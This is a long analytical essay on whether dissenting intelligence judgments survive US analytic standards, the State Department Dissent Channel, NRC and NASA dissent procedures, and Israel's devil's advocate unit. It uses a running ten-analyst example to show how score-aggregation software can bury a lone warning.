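None of the nine standards is mainly about dissent. The one sentence on disagreement between analysts comes at the end of the standard on explaining change. ODNI writes there that significant differences in judgment should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", and gives the example of a difference between two analytic elements, such as two agencies. The wording could cover a lone analyst's view but does not require an office to treat that view as significant. If the ten analysts in the running example all work in one office, its managers could leave out the 40 per cent estimate and argue that they had complied.

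The current directive's text does not mention dissent channels or footnoted alternative views. Curlee (2026), who spent years as a CIA analyst and knows how agencies work in practice, credits the directive with both in *What They Want to Hear*.

The standards protect the tenth analyst's reasons more than the dissent itself. Analysts should acknowledge significant contrary information and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also list indicators, meaning signs that would make an alternative more or less likely. These duties apply even if nobody dissents, so the nine analysts at 2 per cent would still have to consider whether the cancelled leave pointed to an attack. But the analysts who write up an alternative may find it unconvincing, which weakens this protection.

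The standard on clear argument can work against a dissenter. It calls for a main message up front, drawn from all the judgments. The dissents on Iraq lost much of their force because readers remembered the headline.

The directive has a seven-step likelihood scale with two approved terms for each step. The table shows where the ten analysts' estimates would fall on this scale, and where the scores that different formulas produce from them would fall.

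| Range | Approved terms | Estimates and scores in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote | The nine analysts and the median (2%), average of log-odds (2.8%), quarter-weight mean (3.0%) |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | Plain mean (5.8%) |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable | The tenth analyst (40%) |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | None |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable | None |
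| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable | None |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain | None |

The choice of formula therefore determines whether a minister reads "almost no chance" or "very unlikely". The extremized score of 0.014 per cent has no approved term because the scale starts at 1 per cent.

US intelligence standards ban putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two. Software that used the quarter-weight mean would not break this rule, which covers only sentences, but it would still cause that confusion. The mean turns the tenth analyst's low confidence into a lower likelihood, and a reader who has only the result cannot separate them.

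### Testing a score against the standards

Suppose the software reports a 5.8 per cent chance of attack this week and nothing else.

The directive's sourcing standard calls for an account of where the information came from and how far to trust it. The ten analysts may share only two sources, so counting analysts would make the evidence look much broader than it is. The standard also covers methods, so the reader should learn which formula produced the number.

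The score expresses uncertainty only as a likelihood, with no confidence level and no reason for doubt. Averaging the analysts' confidence levels would not solve this. Nine people may be confident in their reading of the old file, but their confidence is weak evidence that a figure is well founded when it depends on an unchecked report. Someone has to judge the confidence of the combined estimate separately.

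The standard on assumptions is harder to meet because the most important assumptions are in the formula. Analysts should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The choice between the plain mean and the average of log-odds is such an assumption, since it determines whether the alarm sounds in the example, but in software it would normally be a setting.

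A single number also leaves out the alternative explanations: the unit may have cancelled leave to prepare for an attack or to hold an exercise, or the source may be wrong. None of the ten analysts believes the average of 5.8 per cent, which is a problem under the accuracy standard too, because the customer should receive the message the analyst intended to send.

A graph of past scores is not enough to explain a change. When ten more analysts at 2 per cent lower the score to 3.9, a reader might think the danger had receded, although nothing had happened at the border. Under the directive, analysts are expected to explain how new information or different reasoning led to a judgment, so the software would need to distinguish changes in evidence from changes in the group, the weights or the formula.

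The score alone fails all five tests. The next table shows a record that would give it a reasonable chance of passing, filled in for the running example.

| Standard | What to store with the score | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | Each distinct source, its reliability, who has read it, and the formula | One file read by all ten; one new, unchecked source read by the tenth analyst; plain mean |
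| Uncertainty | Every likelihood and confidence level in separate fields, with reasons | Nine at 2%; one at 40%, low confidence, source unchecked |
| Assumptions | Base rate, weights, and the result under other reasonable choices | 2% base rate, equal weights; 2.8% with log-odds, which is below the alert threshold |
| Alternatives | Rival explanations and the signs that would favour each | Attack, exercise or false report; look for other units cancelling leave |
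| Change | Previous score and the cause of any movement | Up from 2% because of the tenth analyst's report |

Analysts must supply most of this record, including the reasons and the rival explanations, though software can store who opened a file and rerun the formula with other weights. The directive lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose and timetable, so an hourly alert could carry a short version of the record with a link to the rest. A coloured warning light would still be covered, because analytic content in visual form should also meet the other standards.

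Reports written by people can have the same gaps. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note on Chinese intentions towards President Donald Trump. According to Curlee, it lacked a date, a serial number, an authoring office, a description of its sources and the usual language of probability.

### Does the directive on AI close the gap?

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive that entitles staff to reject an AI tool's findings, also requires agencies, where relevant, to have AI "designed and deployed to enable IC [intelligence community] personnel to adhere to analytic standards". Agencies must keep data traceable from a tool's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" data, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

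The traceability rule would support much of the record in the table. A watermark would help less, because it shows a reader that AI was involved but not that one analyst out of ten disagreed. A program that only averages numbers might fall outside the directive, which defines AI partly by its use of a model to draw inferences. In that case, neither the watermark requirement nor the traceability rule would apply to the simplest scoring tools.

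The AI directive has one line on analytic bias and leaves the subject to Directive 203. But Directive 203 has no explicit rules on technology, as McMahon points out, and its passage on bias concerns analysts' awareness of their own reasoning. A filter that has learned to rank unusual reports low could therefore fall outside what both directives say about bias. The AI directive does require audits and continuing performance tests, which might expose such a filter if testers checked the reports it discarded as well as those it passed on.

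McMahon, a US government analyst writing while a fellow at Harvard, described what a generative AI tool that writes text would have to do to meet two of the standards. To separate information from judgment, it would have to cite its source documents, quote their exact words and let an analyst reproduce its findings. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those facts before describing the driving as evasive. It should then say what supports that description, and revise it if a later report showed that someone else was driving.

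To satisfy the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to offer a plausible second explanation and show why the evidence for it was weaker. McMahon thought AI tools might well meet all these criteria, but proposed them as the basis for an experiment and reported no results. Language models have improved greatly since 2024 and can now format an answer with citations and alternatives fairly easily. A harder requirement, which McMahon takes from the US standards institute NIST, is that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached its output.

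An average meets that requirement, because anyone can check that 58 divided by 10 is 5.8. But the arithmetic does not explain why the tenth analyst is worried, so a score whose calculation is fully explainable can still be inadequate as analysis. A language model, by contrast, can write a persuasive explanation that may have little to do with how it produced its answer.

Generative tools may also draw analysts towards the most common interpretation. A model could fill the section on alternatives with familiar possibilities and leave out an unusual one that a single analyst had noticed. The draft would appear to meet the standards, so a busy reviewer might not look further. The experiments on public opinions lend some support to this concern, because AI summaries represented minority views less well than other views, although the experiments did not involve intelligence reports. An agency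 could reduce the risk by having analysts write down their own hypotheses before they consult the tool.

McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to Directive 203 that would require analysts to rely on their own judgment when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The current text contains no such paragraph, though the AI directive addresses some of the same points. McMahon limited the wording to assessments and left out the mass of data that machines process beforehand, partly because analysts may not know when AI has sorted it. That limit is practical, but it means the proposed paragraph would not apply to the filtering stage.

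### Do analysts follow the standards?

Every agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report to ODNI each year. Few results are public, so outsiders depend on practitioners' accounts and occasional surveys.

A former analyst says in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's scale. According to the article, analysts prefer plain words such as "likely", and much of the best work goes to customers by email or phone.

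This is one person's experience, and it partly depends on what counts as using the scale. The directive requires analysts to use approved terms, such as "likely", but not to print the percentages. An analyst who writes "likely" without thinking of 55 to 80 per cent meets that requirement without applying the range the word stands for.

The article proposes four steps instead of seven, arguing that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. The existing steps are mostly 10 to 25 points wide, so the objection is overstated. The change would have mixed effects on warnings. The tenth analyst's 40 per cent would become "possible", which sounds more serious than "unlikely". But the lowest step seems to cover everything below 30 per cent, so a rise from 2 to 14 per cent, the effect of cancelled leave in the earlier example, would not change the wording. On the present scale,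 that rise moves the estimate from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely".

Surveys suggest that the rules on objectivity have not removed pressure on analysts. The Intercept (2024) cites a 2015 survey at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East. More than 65 per cent of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, for reasons that included editorial disagreement, politics and conflict with an established line of analysis. The figure measures belief, not proven cases. Conflict with an established line is the problem a lone dissenter faces, and it can arise without any political motive.

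The CIA's ombudsman also surveys staff each year. The number worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026). The results are unpublished, and because participation is voluntary, the rise may partly reflect who chose to respond.

Curlee and Feinberg (2026) judge in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Directive 203 brought a modest improvement, mainly by making agencies' products easier to compare when their conclusions differ.

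### The Venezuela assessment

A dispute in 2025 showed what effect the standards can have when political leaders dislike an answer. Senior analysts on the National Intelligence Council write assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. That January, the White House asked the council whether Venezuela's government was directing Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Curlee, who passed on the request as a White House official, recalls that the question closely matched the legal test in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. That law lets a president remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, and the administration wanted to use the law to deport alleged gang members.

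The council concluded in February that the government was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act anyway on 15 March. Nine days later Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the council to "rethink" its assessment, according to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. In April Kent reportedly wrote that the document needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The second version, dated 7 April, reached much the same conclusion as the first.

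This second version handled disagreement between agencies well. The FBI accepted the main judgment but believed some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. The memo named the FBI and gave its view and evidence, including interviews with detained migrants. Most of the other agencies thought the migrants had reasons to incriminate the Venezuelan government, and half a page of the memo explained how analysts had weighed such sources. The memo also listed signs that would change the judgment, such as weapons transfers. An aggregate score would have reduced all this to a low probability that Venezuela was directing the gang.

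In May, after the government released the memo, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her spokesperson said the move was a way to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). WOKV, a US broadcaster, reported that her office also said the two had opposed Trump but gave no examples. ODNI called the press account of Kent's emails "false and fabricated".

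CSIS, a Washington research institute, offers an innocent explanation for the request to rethink. More than a month had passed since the first version, officials had interviewed more migrants, and leaders often ask analysts to revisit a judgment. But CSIS found the accusations against Collins and Langan-Riekhof very hard to believe. Curlee writes that Gabbard removed Collins because he held firm. The timing is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. Kent's reported wish to protect Gabbard and the president is harder to reconcile with the innocent explanation, because new interviews would justify fresh analysis regardless of whom it might embarrass.

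The case shows that a minority view can survive in print. But the FBI's dissent was closer to the administration's position than the majority view was, so the case does not show what would happen to a dissenter whose view was unwelcome. It also shows how little the standards protect people. Directive 203 requires agency heads to ensure that products meet the standards, but it does not restrict their power to remove the authors.

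Leaders can also invoke the standards. In 2026 the CIA retracted 19 finished intelligence products, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, because its director considered them biased. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* accepts that enforcing standards can strengthen an agency, but objects that the CIA made the retraction a public event instead of handling it through an internal review.

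An analyst who suspects political pressure can go to the ombuds, who may counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential. Zulauf, writing as ombuds in *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*, reported that the agencies had not always met their duty of objectivity. But the directive gives the ombuds no power to restore a deleted dissent or a lost job.

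The ombuds reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, who also oversees the standards and the council. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, then acting director, dismissed the deputy director and at least 21 of the council's career staff, according to Curlee and Feinberg. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Jay Clayton has since become director and has made sweeping changes to undo his two predecessors' work. The directive still provides for an ombuds, but the ombuds's independence depends partly on who serves as deputy director.

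Curlee wants Congress to put the standards into law and give the ombuds direct access to the intelligence committees. Anyone who withdrew or substantially revised a product would have to give a written reason, inform the committees and preserve the dissents. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but they would leave a record. Curlee concedes that such a law might not restrain an administration willing to bend it.

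## Does a protected dissent channel get warnings acted on?

Directive 203 gives analysts an ombuds to complain to, but no way to send a disputed judgment directly to the most senior officials. American diplomats have been able to do this since the early 1970s through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Employees can use it to write to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials, and the department has to answer. Hanauer and Connell recommended a formal dissent channel after studying the failures before October 2023, so it matters how well the State Department's channel has worked for people with warnings.

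### What the rules require

Under the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the channel is open to US citizens who work for the department or for certain related agencies, including the foreign aid agency USAID. Contractors, retired staff and foreign citizens may not use it. Excluding foreign citizens rules out a large part of the workforce. In 2017 the department employed 50,400 local staff at its posts abroad, about twice its number of diplomats and civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). Local staff may be the first to notice trouble in their own country.

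A message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy that the writer cannot raise fully and in time by ordinary means. Complaints about management, waste or lawbreaking go to other offices. The Policy Planning Staff, a small group that advises the secretary and runs the channel, may reject messages that do not qualify. Writers should also make sure their views are "well-grounded and well-argued". The tenth analyst might hesitate to send a message because the estimate rests on one unchecked source and disputes a forecast instead of a policy.

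The writer of a dissent needs nobody's approval, though the rules encourage talking to the supervisor first. An ambassador who is asked to transmit a dissent must send it promptly, even if they disagree with it. Policy Planning then gives copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs and two other officials. It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules do not say that the secretary must read the dissent.

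Managers are not allowed to hold a dissent against its writer in a performance review. Anyone who retaliates or reveals the writer's identity to people outside the procedure faces discipline. The department's inspector general investigates complaints. The senior readers still learn who wrote the message, because the standard format opens with the writer's name.

The procedure had changed little by October 2023, when Salman Ahmed, then head of Policy Planning, described it to Congress. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), he said the department aimed to reply in 30 to 60 days and answered urgent messages faster. By then the department had abolished one safeguard, an independent chair of its staff forum who had to approve each reply, though Ahmed said it had since restored something similar.

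The State Department's dissent channel still formally exists. The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2 September 2026) exempts internal dissents from the checks that apply to employees' public statements. But new employees may not know about the channel. AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that orientation training no longer mentions it.

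### How often do diplomats use it?

In *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, Bird (1984) counted 123 Dissent Channel messages between 1971 and November 1984. Berndt and Holzer, a department historian and a former manager of the channel, report 404 in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017 in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. Both counts peak in 1977, but Bird found 28 messages that year and Berndt and Holzer found 33.

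The department had about 25,000 diplomats and civil servants in 2017, so nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people, although some messages have many signatures.

Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether such low use is a bad sign. Diplomats sent only five messages in 1983 and three in most of 1984. Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service, told Bird that the decline might mean ordinary debate was working. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the staff forum, blamed fear of retribution. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, said he did not know whether orthodoxy or fear explained it. Settling the question would require finding out how many people disagreed with a policy and kept quiet. Mansuri and colleagues could measure that in AI agents by asking each one privately, but few diplomats would expect it to be safe to answer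 such a question from their employer.

### Four messages and their outcomes

A message can reach the right people and get a reply without affecting what the government does. For four well-known dissents, the table shows separately whether the message reached the right people, whether it got a reply, and whether it affected government action.

| Message | Did senior officials read it? | Did they answer it? | Did the decision change? |
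|---|---|---|---|
| Blood telegram, 1971 | Yes | No known reply; the administration recalled Blood | No |
| Travel-ban memo, 2017 | They knew of it, at least from the press | A White House spokesman told objectors to accept the policy or leave | Not visibly |
| Kabul cable, 2021 | Yes | Yes, in seven days | The withdrawal went ahead; officials dispute the effect on planning |
| USAID message, 2025 | Unclear | No known reply; a signer says the secretary denied it existed | No |

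In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. On 6 April, staff at the American consulate in Dacca sent a telegram urging Washington to act. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it, and his career never recovered. Neither he nor his staff knew that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between for a secret approach to China. According to Kopp, a former diplomat, Kissinger thought the staff had written the telegram to leak it, and the secretary of state called it "outrageous".

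The Congressional Research Service notes that the telegram also predicted the emergence of a new nation, and Bangladesh won its independence that December. The forecast's accuracy did not help, because Nixon and Kissinger cared more about China than about what happened in Dacca.

The channel did not formally exist yet. The department had declared in February 1971 that officers could dissent without penalty, but it had not said who would receive a dissent or what they should do with it. According to Berndt and Holzer, the staff forum objected to the first instructions that November because the instructions did not oblige anyone to act. The department officially created the channel, with an office responsible for replies, in April 1972.

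The 2017 memo opposed President Trump's order barring travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. About 1,000 employees reportedly signed it as it circulated online, and the press had a copy before the department did. The White House spokesman, Sean Spicer, said of the signers, "They should either get with the program, or they can go." The administration replaced the order that March, but only after courts had blocked it.

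In 2025 a group of officers warned that dismantling USAID would endanger American staff and worsen humanitarian crises. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the administration went on to dismantle the agency. The journal belongs to the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, which gave the officers an award, so it is not a neutral source. Eric Burkett, one of the officers, was proud of the message "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed.

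### The Kabul cable

On 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, 23 officials from the embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable. They warned of rapid Taliban gains and the collapse of the Afghan security forces, and recommended ways to speed up an evacuation, according to The American Prospect, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who later read the cable, said the State Department replied on 20 July, according to Amu TV. Kabul fell on 15 August.

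A reply in seven days was quick for the channel. The department's usual deadline was thirty working days. Counted from 13 July, that period ended on 24 August, nine days after the city fell.

The cable brought new people into work on Afghanistan. Ahmed told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that before the cable arrived, his staff had played almost no part in Afghan policy and had no officer dedicated to the country. They then studied what a Taliban takeover would mean for American law, diplomatic recognition and counterterrorism. Ahmed asked for briefings, and his own involvement "went up precipitously", though he said the Taliban's advance was drawing in more and more officials anyway. Much of this work concerned the aftermath of a collapse, while the embassy officials had wanted to speed up the evacuation before a collapse happened.

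The cable's effect on the evacuation is less clear. On 14 July, one day after the cable, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, but planning for them must have begun before the cable was sent. The department's spokesman said officials had incorporated the dissenters' views into policy and planning, according to Dawn's *US diplomats sent cable in mid-July warning of potential swift Taliban takeover*. Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said nobody had correctly predicted a collapse within days.

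McCaul (2023), the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read the cable and the reply two years later and called the department's response "grossly inadequate". At a hearing, he told Antony Blinken, the secretary of state in 2021, that Blinken's deputy had testified that he took no step to answer the cries for help. Blinken said this was incorrect, according to the committee. McCaul was investigating the other party's administration and knew how the summer had ended. Both would have made the warning look clearer and the response worse.

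McCaul also wrote that the department's one-page summary, which he had seen earlier, did not convey the cable's urgency. He had a motive to say so, because he wanted every member of his committee to see the cable. Even so, a decision-maker can guard against losing that urgency by reading the original.

A further problem was that the channel's list of readers can leave out the person who has to decide. The withdrawal was the president's decision, but The American Prospect reports that the cable's main points did not immediately reach the White House.

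One clearer effect came later, when a review of the withdrawal recommended that Policy Planning look regularly at events 6 to 18 months ahead that were not the most likely but would do great harm. Ahmed now chaired meetings on these with the department's top officials, who checked whether anyone had a plan for them. This gives an unlikely danger some attention without anyone having to raise its estimated probability. Ahmed had heard that a similar effort in the 1990s had not lasted.

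### Fear, leaks and the safety valve

Several early cases of retaliation against the channel's users are well documented. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus office, used the channel to oppose Kissinger's policy on the island. He lost that post within days and waited five months for a reply, which only acknowledged his message. He later became an ambassador.

Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, was closer to the position of a lone analyst. He believed that communists did not control the country's trade unions. His embassy disagreed and refused to forward some of his reports, so in 1977 he sent as many as a dozen messages through the channel. He received the lowest performance rating of his career and took early retirement. In late 1978 a grievance board found that he had used the channel properly and that his superiors had penalised him for it. The board removed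 the poor ratings from his file but would not reprimand the two ambassadors, who were political appointees and had no personnel files to hold a letter of reprimand. Bird, who tells both stories, also describes an officer in Argentina whose ratings suffered after he reported on human rights abuses.

These cases show that the protection could fail, but not how often. They would not include people who suffered quietly or people who dissented without any trouble. Nearly a third of respondents to a 2025 survey of the Foreign Service had reconsidered their career plans that year, and they named fear of retaliation among the reasons, according to AFSA's *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*. This evidence is broader but less direct, because it is not specific to dissenters.

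Leaks are another risk. In 2016 a draft memo on Syria with more than 50 signers leaked to the press, and the travel-ban memo leaked a few months later. Kopp argues that a message signed by many people is sure to leak and then becomes a political statement to the public. A thousand signatures show how strongly people oppose a policy, but they would add little to a warning unless the signers had separate evidence.

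People who want to protect the channel disagree about how much secrecy it needs. Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* opposed handing over the Kabul cable, and a former ambassador replied there that releasing it without names would do no harm. McCaul thought diplomats would be discouraged by officials ignoring their warnings, not by Congress reading them. Yearly message counts before and after each leak would help test these claims.

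Critics have long suspected that the channel exists to let diplomats vent their frustration. William Macomber, who helped set it up, praised the right to dissent but added, "we want to keep it in the house". Even Boyatt said it "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions" over policy, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*. In 1984 reformers within the department complained that neither the secretary nor the under secretary ever saw the messages.

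Only one of the dissents Bird described clearly succeeded, a request from Panama for signs warning travellers about a dangerous highway. Another, from Geneva, won a small exception to a ban on voting for new United Nations spending. Both asked for little. A dissent from the 1970s against seating the Khmer Rouge at the UN initially persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but officials responsible for the region changed his mind. The Congressional Research Service mentions a larger success, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. Three years of war and diplomacy separated the message from the agreement, so its contribution is hard to judge.

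Berndt and Holzer reply that people should not judge the channel only by policy reversals. They write that messages have started reviews, shifted timetables, brought other offices into a discussion and affected how leaders saw the same problem years later. They also point out that most dissent at the department happens in ordinary meetings and memos. Their account is plausible, and Ahmed's testimony about Kabul supports part of it. But Holzer used to run the channel, and outsiders cannot check the recent examples because they are still secret.

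Berndt and Holzer also call some early messages prescient, including ones about Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Zaire. A June 1978 dissent forecast that opponents would overthrow Mobutu "sooner or later". They did so almost nineteen years later, in May 1997. Nobody could have proved the forecast wrong while Mobutu was in power, and it gave officials no date to prepare for. An officer in Poland did better by warning that martial law was about to begin there, as it did in December 1981. The department never replied because events had overtaken the cable, and an official familiar with the case asked Bird whether the department should have congratulated the officer.

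### Two systems for engineers

Engineers' disagreements are often easier to examine than diplomats', because both sides can test a claim about a weld or a valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two formal procedures for dissent. Employees who disagree with a document they are asked to approve can file a "non-concurrence", which goes with the document to the official who signs it. They can challenge an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion".

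When an employee files a differing professional opinion, a senior manager appoints a small panel of people who have not worked on the issue. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places. The panel studies the question and reports to the manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The NRC has target dates for each step, and the employee can ask it to publish the file.

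Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a detailed technical answer, but the process took about fourteen months, and the plant kept running throughout. There has been no large earthquake there since to show who was right.

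The NRC's procedure has not removed the fear of reprisal either. An internal study in 2018 found that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it.

NASA strengthened its own system after losing a second space shuttle. Foam struck Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, and engineers wanted satellite images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it to the managers because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

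Under the later procedure, people involved in a NASA decision can agree with it, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. A dissenter and the decision-maker together write down the facts they both accept, their positions and their recommendations. They take this to the next level of management and to the corresponding "technical authority", a line of engineering, safety or medical officials who do not answer to the project. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. The project keeps a record of the outcome.

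In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because a launch with a 1 per cent chance of disaster ends safely 99 times in 100. Griffin did know the objections to the launch when he approved it, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's.

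### What software could copy

A duty to reply is the easiest feature to build. Software could keep a dissenting report open until a named person records a reason for accepting or rejecting it. The deadline should depend on the period the warning covers. The tenth analyst warns of a possible attack this week, so a reply due in six weeks would be useless, and even an acknowledgement within two working days would use up much of the time available. A program could set the deadline at a tenth of the warning period, which is about 17 hours for a one-week warning.

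An official can meet any deadline by sending an empty reply. After one diplomat objected to renewing relations with Sudan in 1975, he got what his ambassador called a "typically mealy-mouthed response". A reply form could make this harder by asking about the dissenter's evidence. In the tenth analyst's case, the person replying would have to state whether anyone had checked the source and what they found.

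Software can also automatically send a copy of the report to a second reader beyond the analyst's immediate superior. A rule in the software would last longer than an informal custom, such as the one that reportedly faded in Unit 8200, unless a new commander had the rule removed. The second reader needs enough knowledge to judge the report, which Policy Planning lacked on Afghanistan. That reader also needs either the authority to act or a quick way to reach someone who has it. The NRC meets the need for knowledge by appointing a panel for each case, but this takes time.

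A service could record dissents in a log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Each entry should hold the dissenter's original words, because a summary may lose their urgency. The log would make it harder for an official to deny that a message existed, at least to anyone with access to the log. It would also preserve the dissenter's name for a future superior to find, so the service should store names separately and restrict who can see them. After some years, the service could count how many dissents had proved correct, including the ones that nobody leaked or remembered.

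Diplomats must choose to use the Dissent Channel and risk their careers by doing so, and they send only about nine messages a year. Software that combines estimates already has the tenth analyst's estimate of 40 per cent. It could prompt the analyst for reasons whenever one estimate is far from the rest and send them on with the number, so that the analyst would not have to file a dissent.

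## Can an appointed red team or a rival agency replace a real dissenter?

A dissent channel is no use when everyone agrees or when the only dissenter keeps quiet. Some organisations therefore appoint people to disagree. In the 2013 film *World War Z*, an Israeli official explains that if nine advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth has to argue that it is real, however unlikely it seems. The rule is fictional, but Israeli Military Intelligence does have a unit that argues the other side. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) retell the scene at the start of *The Devil's Advocate*, their history of that unit.

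The tenth analyst in the running example disagrees because of a report about cancelled leave, whereas the film's tenth adviser disagrees out of duty. An organisation can arrange this dutiful kind of disagreement whenever it likes, in several ways.

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view without necessarily believing the argument. A red team looks for weaknesses in a plan or judgment by thinking as the adversary would. Both usually read the same files as the people they criticise. A rival agency has its own sources and analysts, so it is much more likely to hold a report that nobody else has seen. It also reaches its own judgment, though that may be the same as everyone else's.

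### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's Military Intelligence set up its control department after the surprise attack of 1973. Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its small group of experienced officers can search Military Intelligence's databases and write to its most senior people. Most of the dozens of papers they produce each year are ordinary criticism. A few are formal "ipcha" papers, which argue the opposite of the official assessment whether or not the head of the unit agrees. A procedure adopted in 2008 required the research division to answer each ipcha paper in writing and attend a discussion chaired by its own head or the head of Military Intelligence.

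The unit's best-known success concerned southern Lebanon, which Israeli troops then occupied. Military Intelligence expected that if Israel withdrew without an agreement, the armed group Hezbollah would attack northern Israel more often. In March 1998 Colonel Shmuel Even, the unit's head, wrote that attacks would instead fall, because Hezbollah and its backers would not want to risk what they had just won. Senior officers discussed the paper at length and rejected it. Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office took an interest in the unit's papers, but Barak had already decided to withdraw. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell in the following years, although Hezbollah abducted soldiers that October and a raid in 2006 led to war.

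This success is weaker evidence for role-playing than it seems, because Even himself believed the argument. According to Sternberg and colleagues, he was a real dissenter who happened to run the unit.

A 2010 paper on Egypt was closer to true devil's advocacy. It argued that Egypt's security establishment opposed President Hosni Mubarak's planned transfer of power to a chosen successor, and that pent-up public anger would break out around the time of his death. Despite the 2008 procedure, the research division circulated no reply and nobody held the required discussion. The unit did present the paper on 17 January 2011, at one department head's invitation, and the audience asked the officers what they themselves thought. They said they agreed with the official assessment that an orderly succession was likely, but that it understated the risk of mass protest. The Egyptian revolution began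 eight days later. The officers' own view was more useful than the paper's, but they shared it with the audience only when asked.

In the Syrian case, the correct warning came from an ordinary analyst, not the devil's advocate unit. In January 2006 an officer identified as Major Y. suggested that Syria was building a nuclear reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. He called his paper a basis for brainstorming, set the theory beside the opposite one and put "out of the box" in the title. He later said he had presented it as a kind of ipcha paper to reduce the risk to his reputation. Some colleagues thought he had lost his mind. But he had also recommended searching aerial images for suspicious buildings near the river, and within months analysts had picked out the right one. In November 2006 the devil's advocate unit judged that Syria's nuclear work was still at an early stage. Israel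 bombed a nearly finished reactor in September 2007.

Sternberg and colleagues warn that these accounts, most of which come from the unit's own former officers, are one-sided. They also reject judging the unit by how often it was right, because in their view its purpose is to change how other people think. If it were more accurate than the research division, they argue, Military Intelligence should replace the division with it. That is a fair objection to a simple tally, but outsiders can hardly check whether the unit changes how people think. A service could at least count how many papers led someone to collect new information or revise an estimate.

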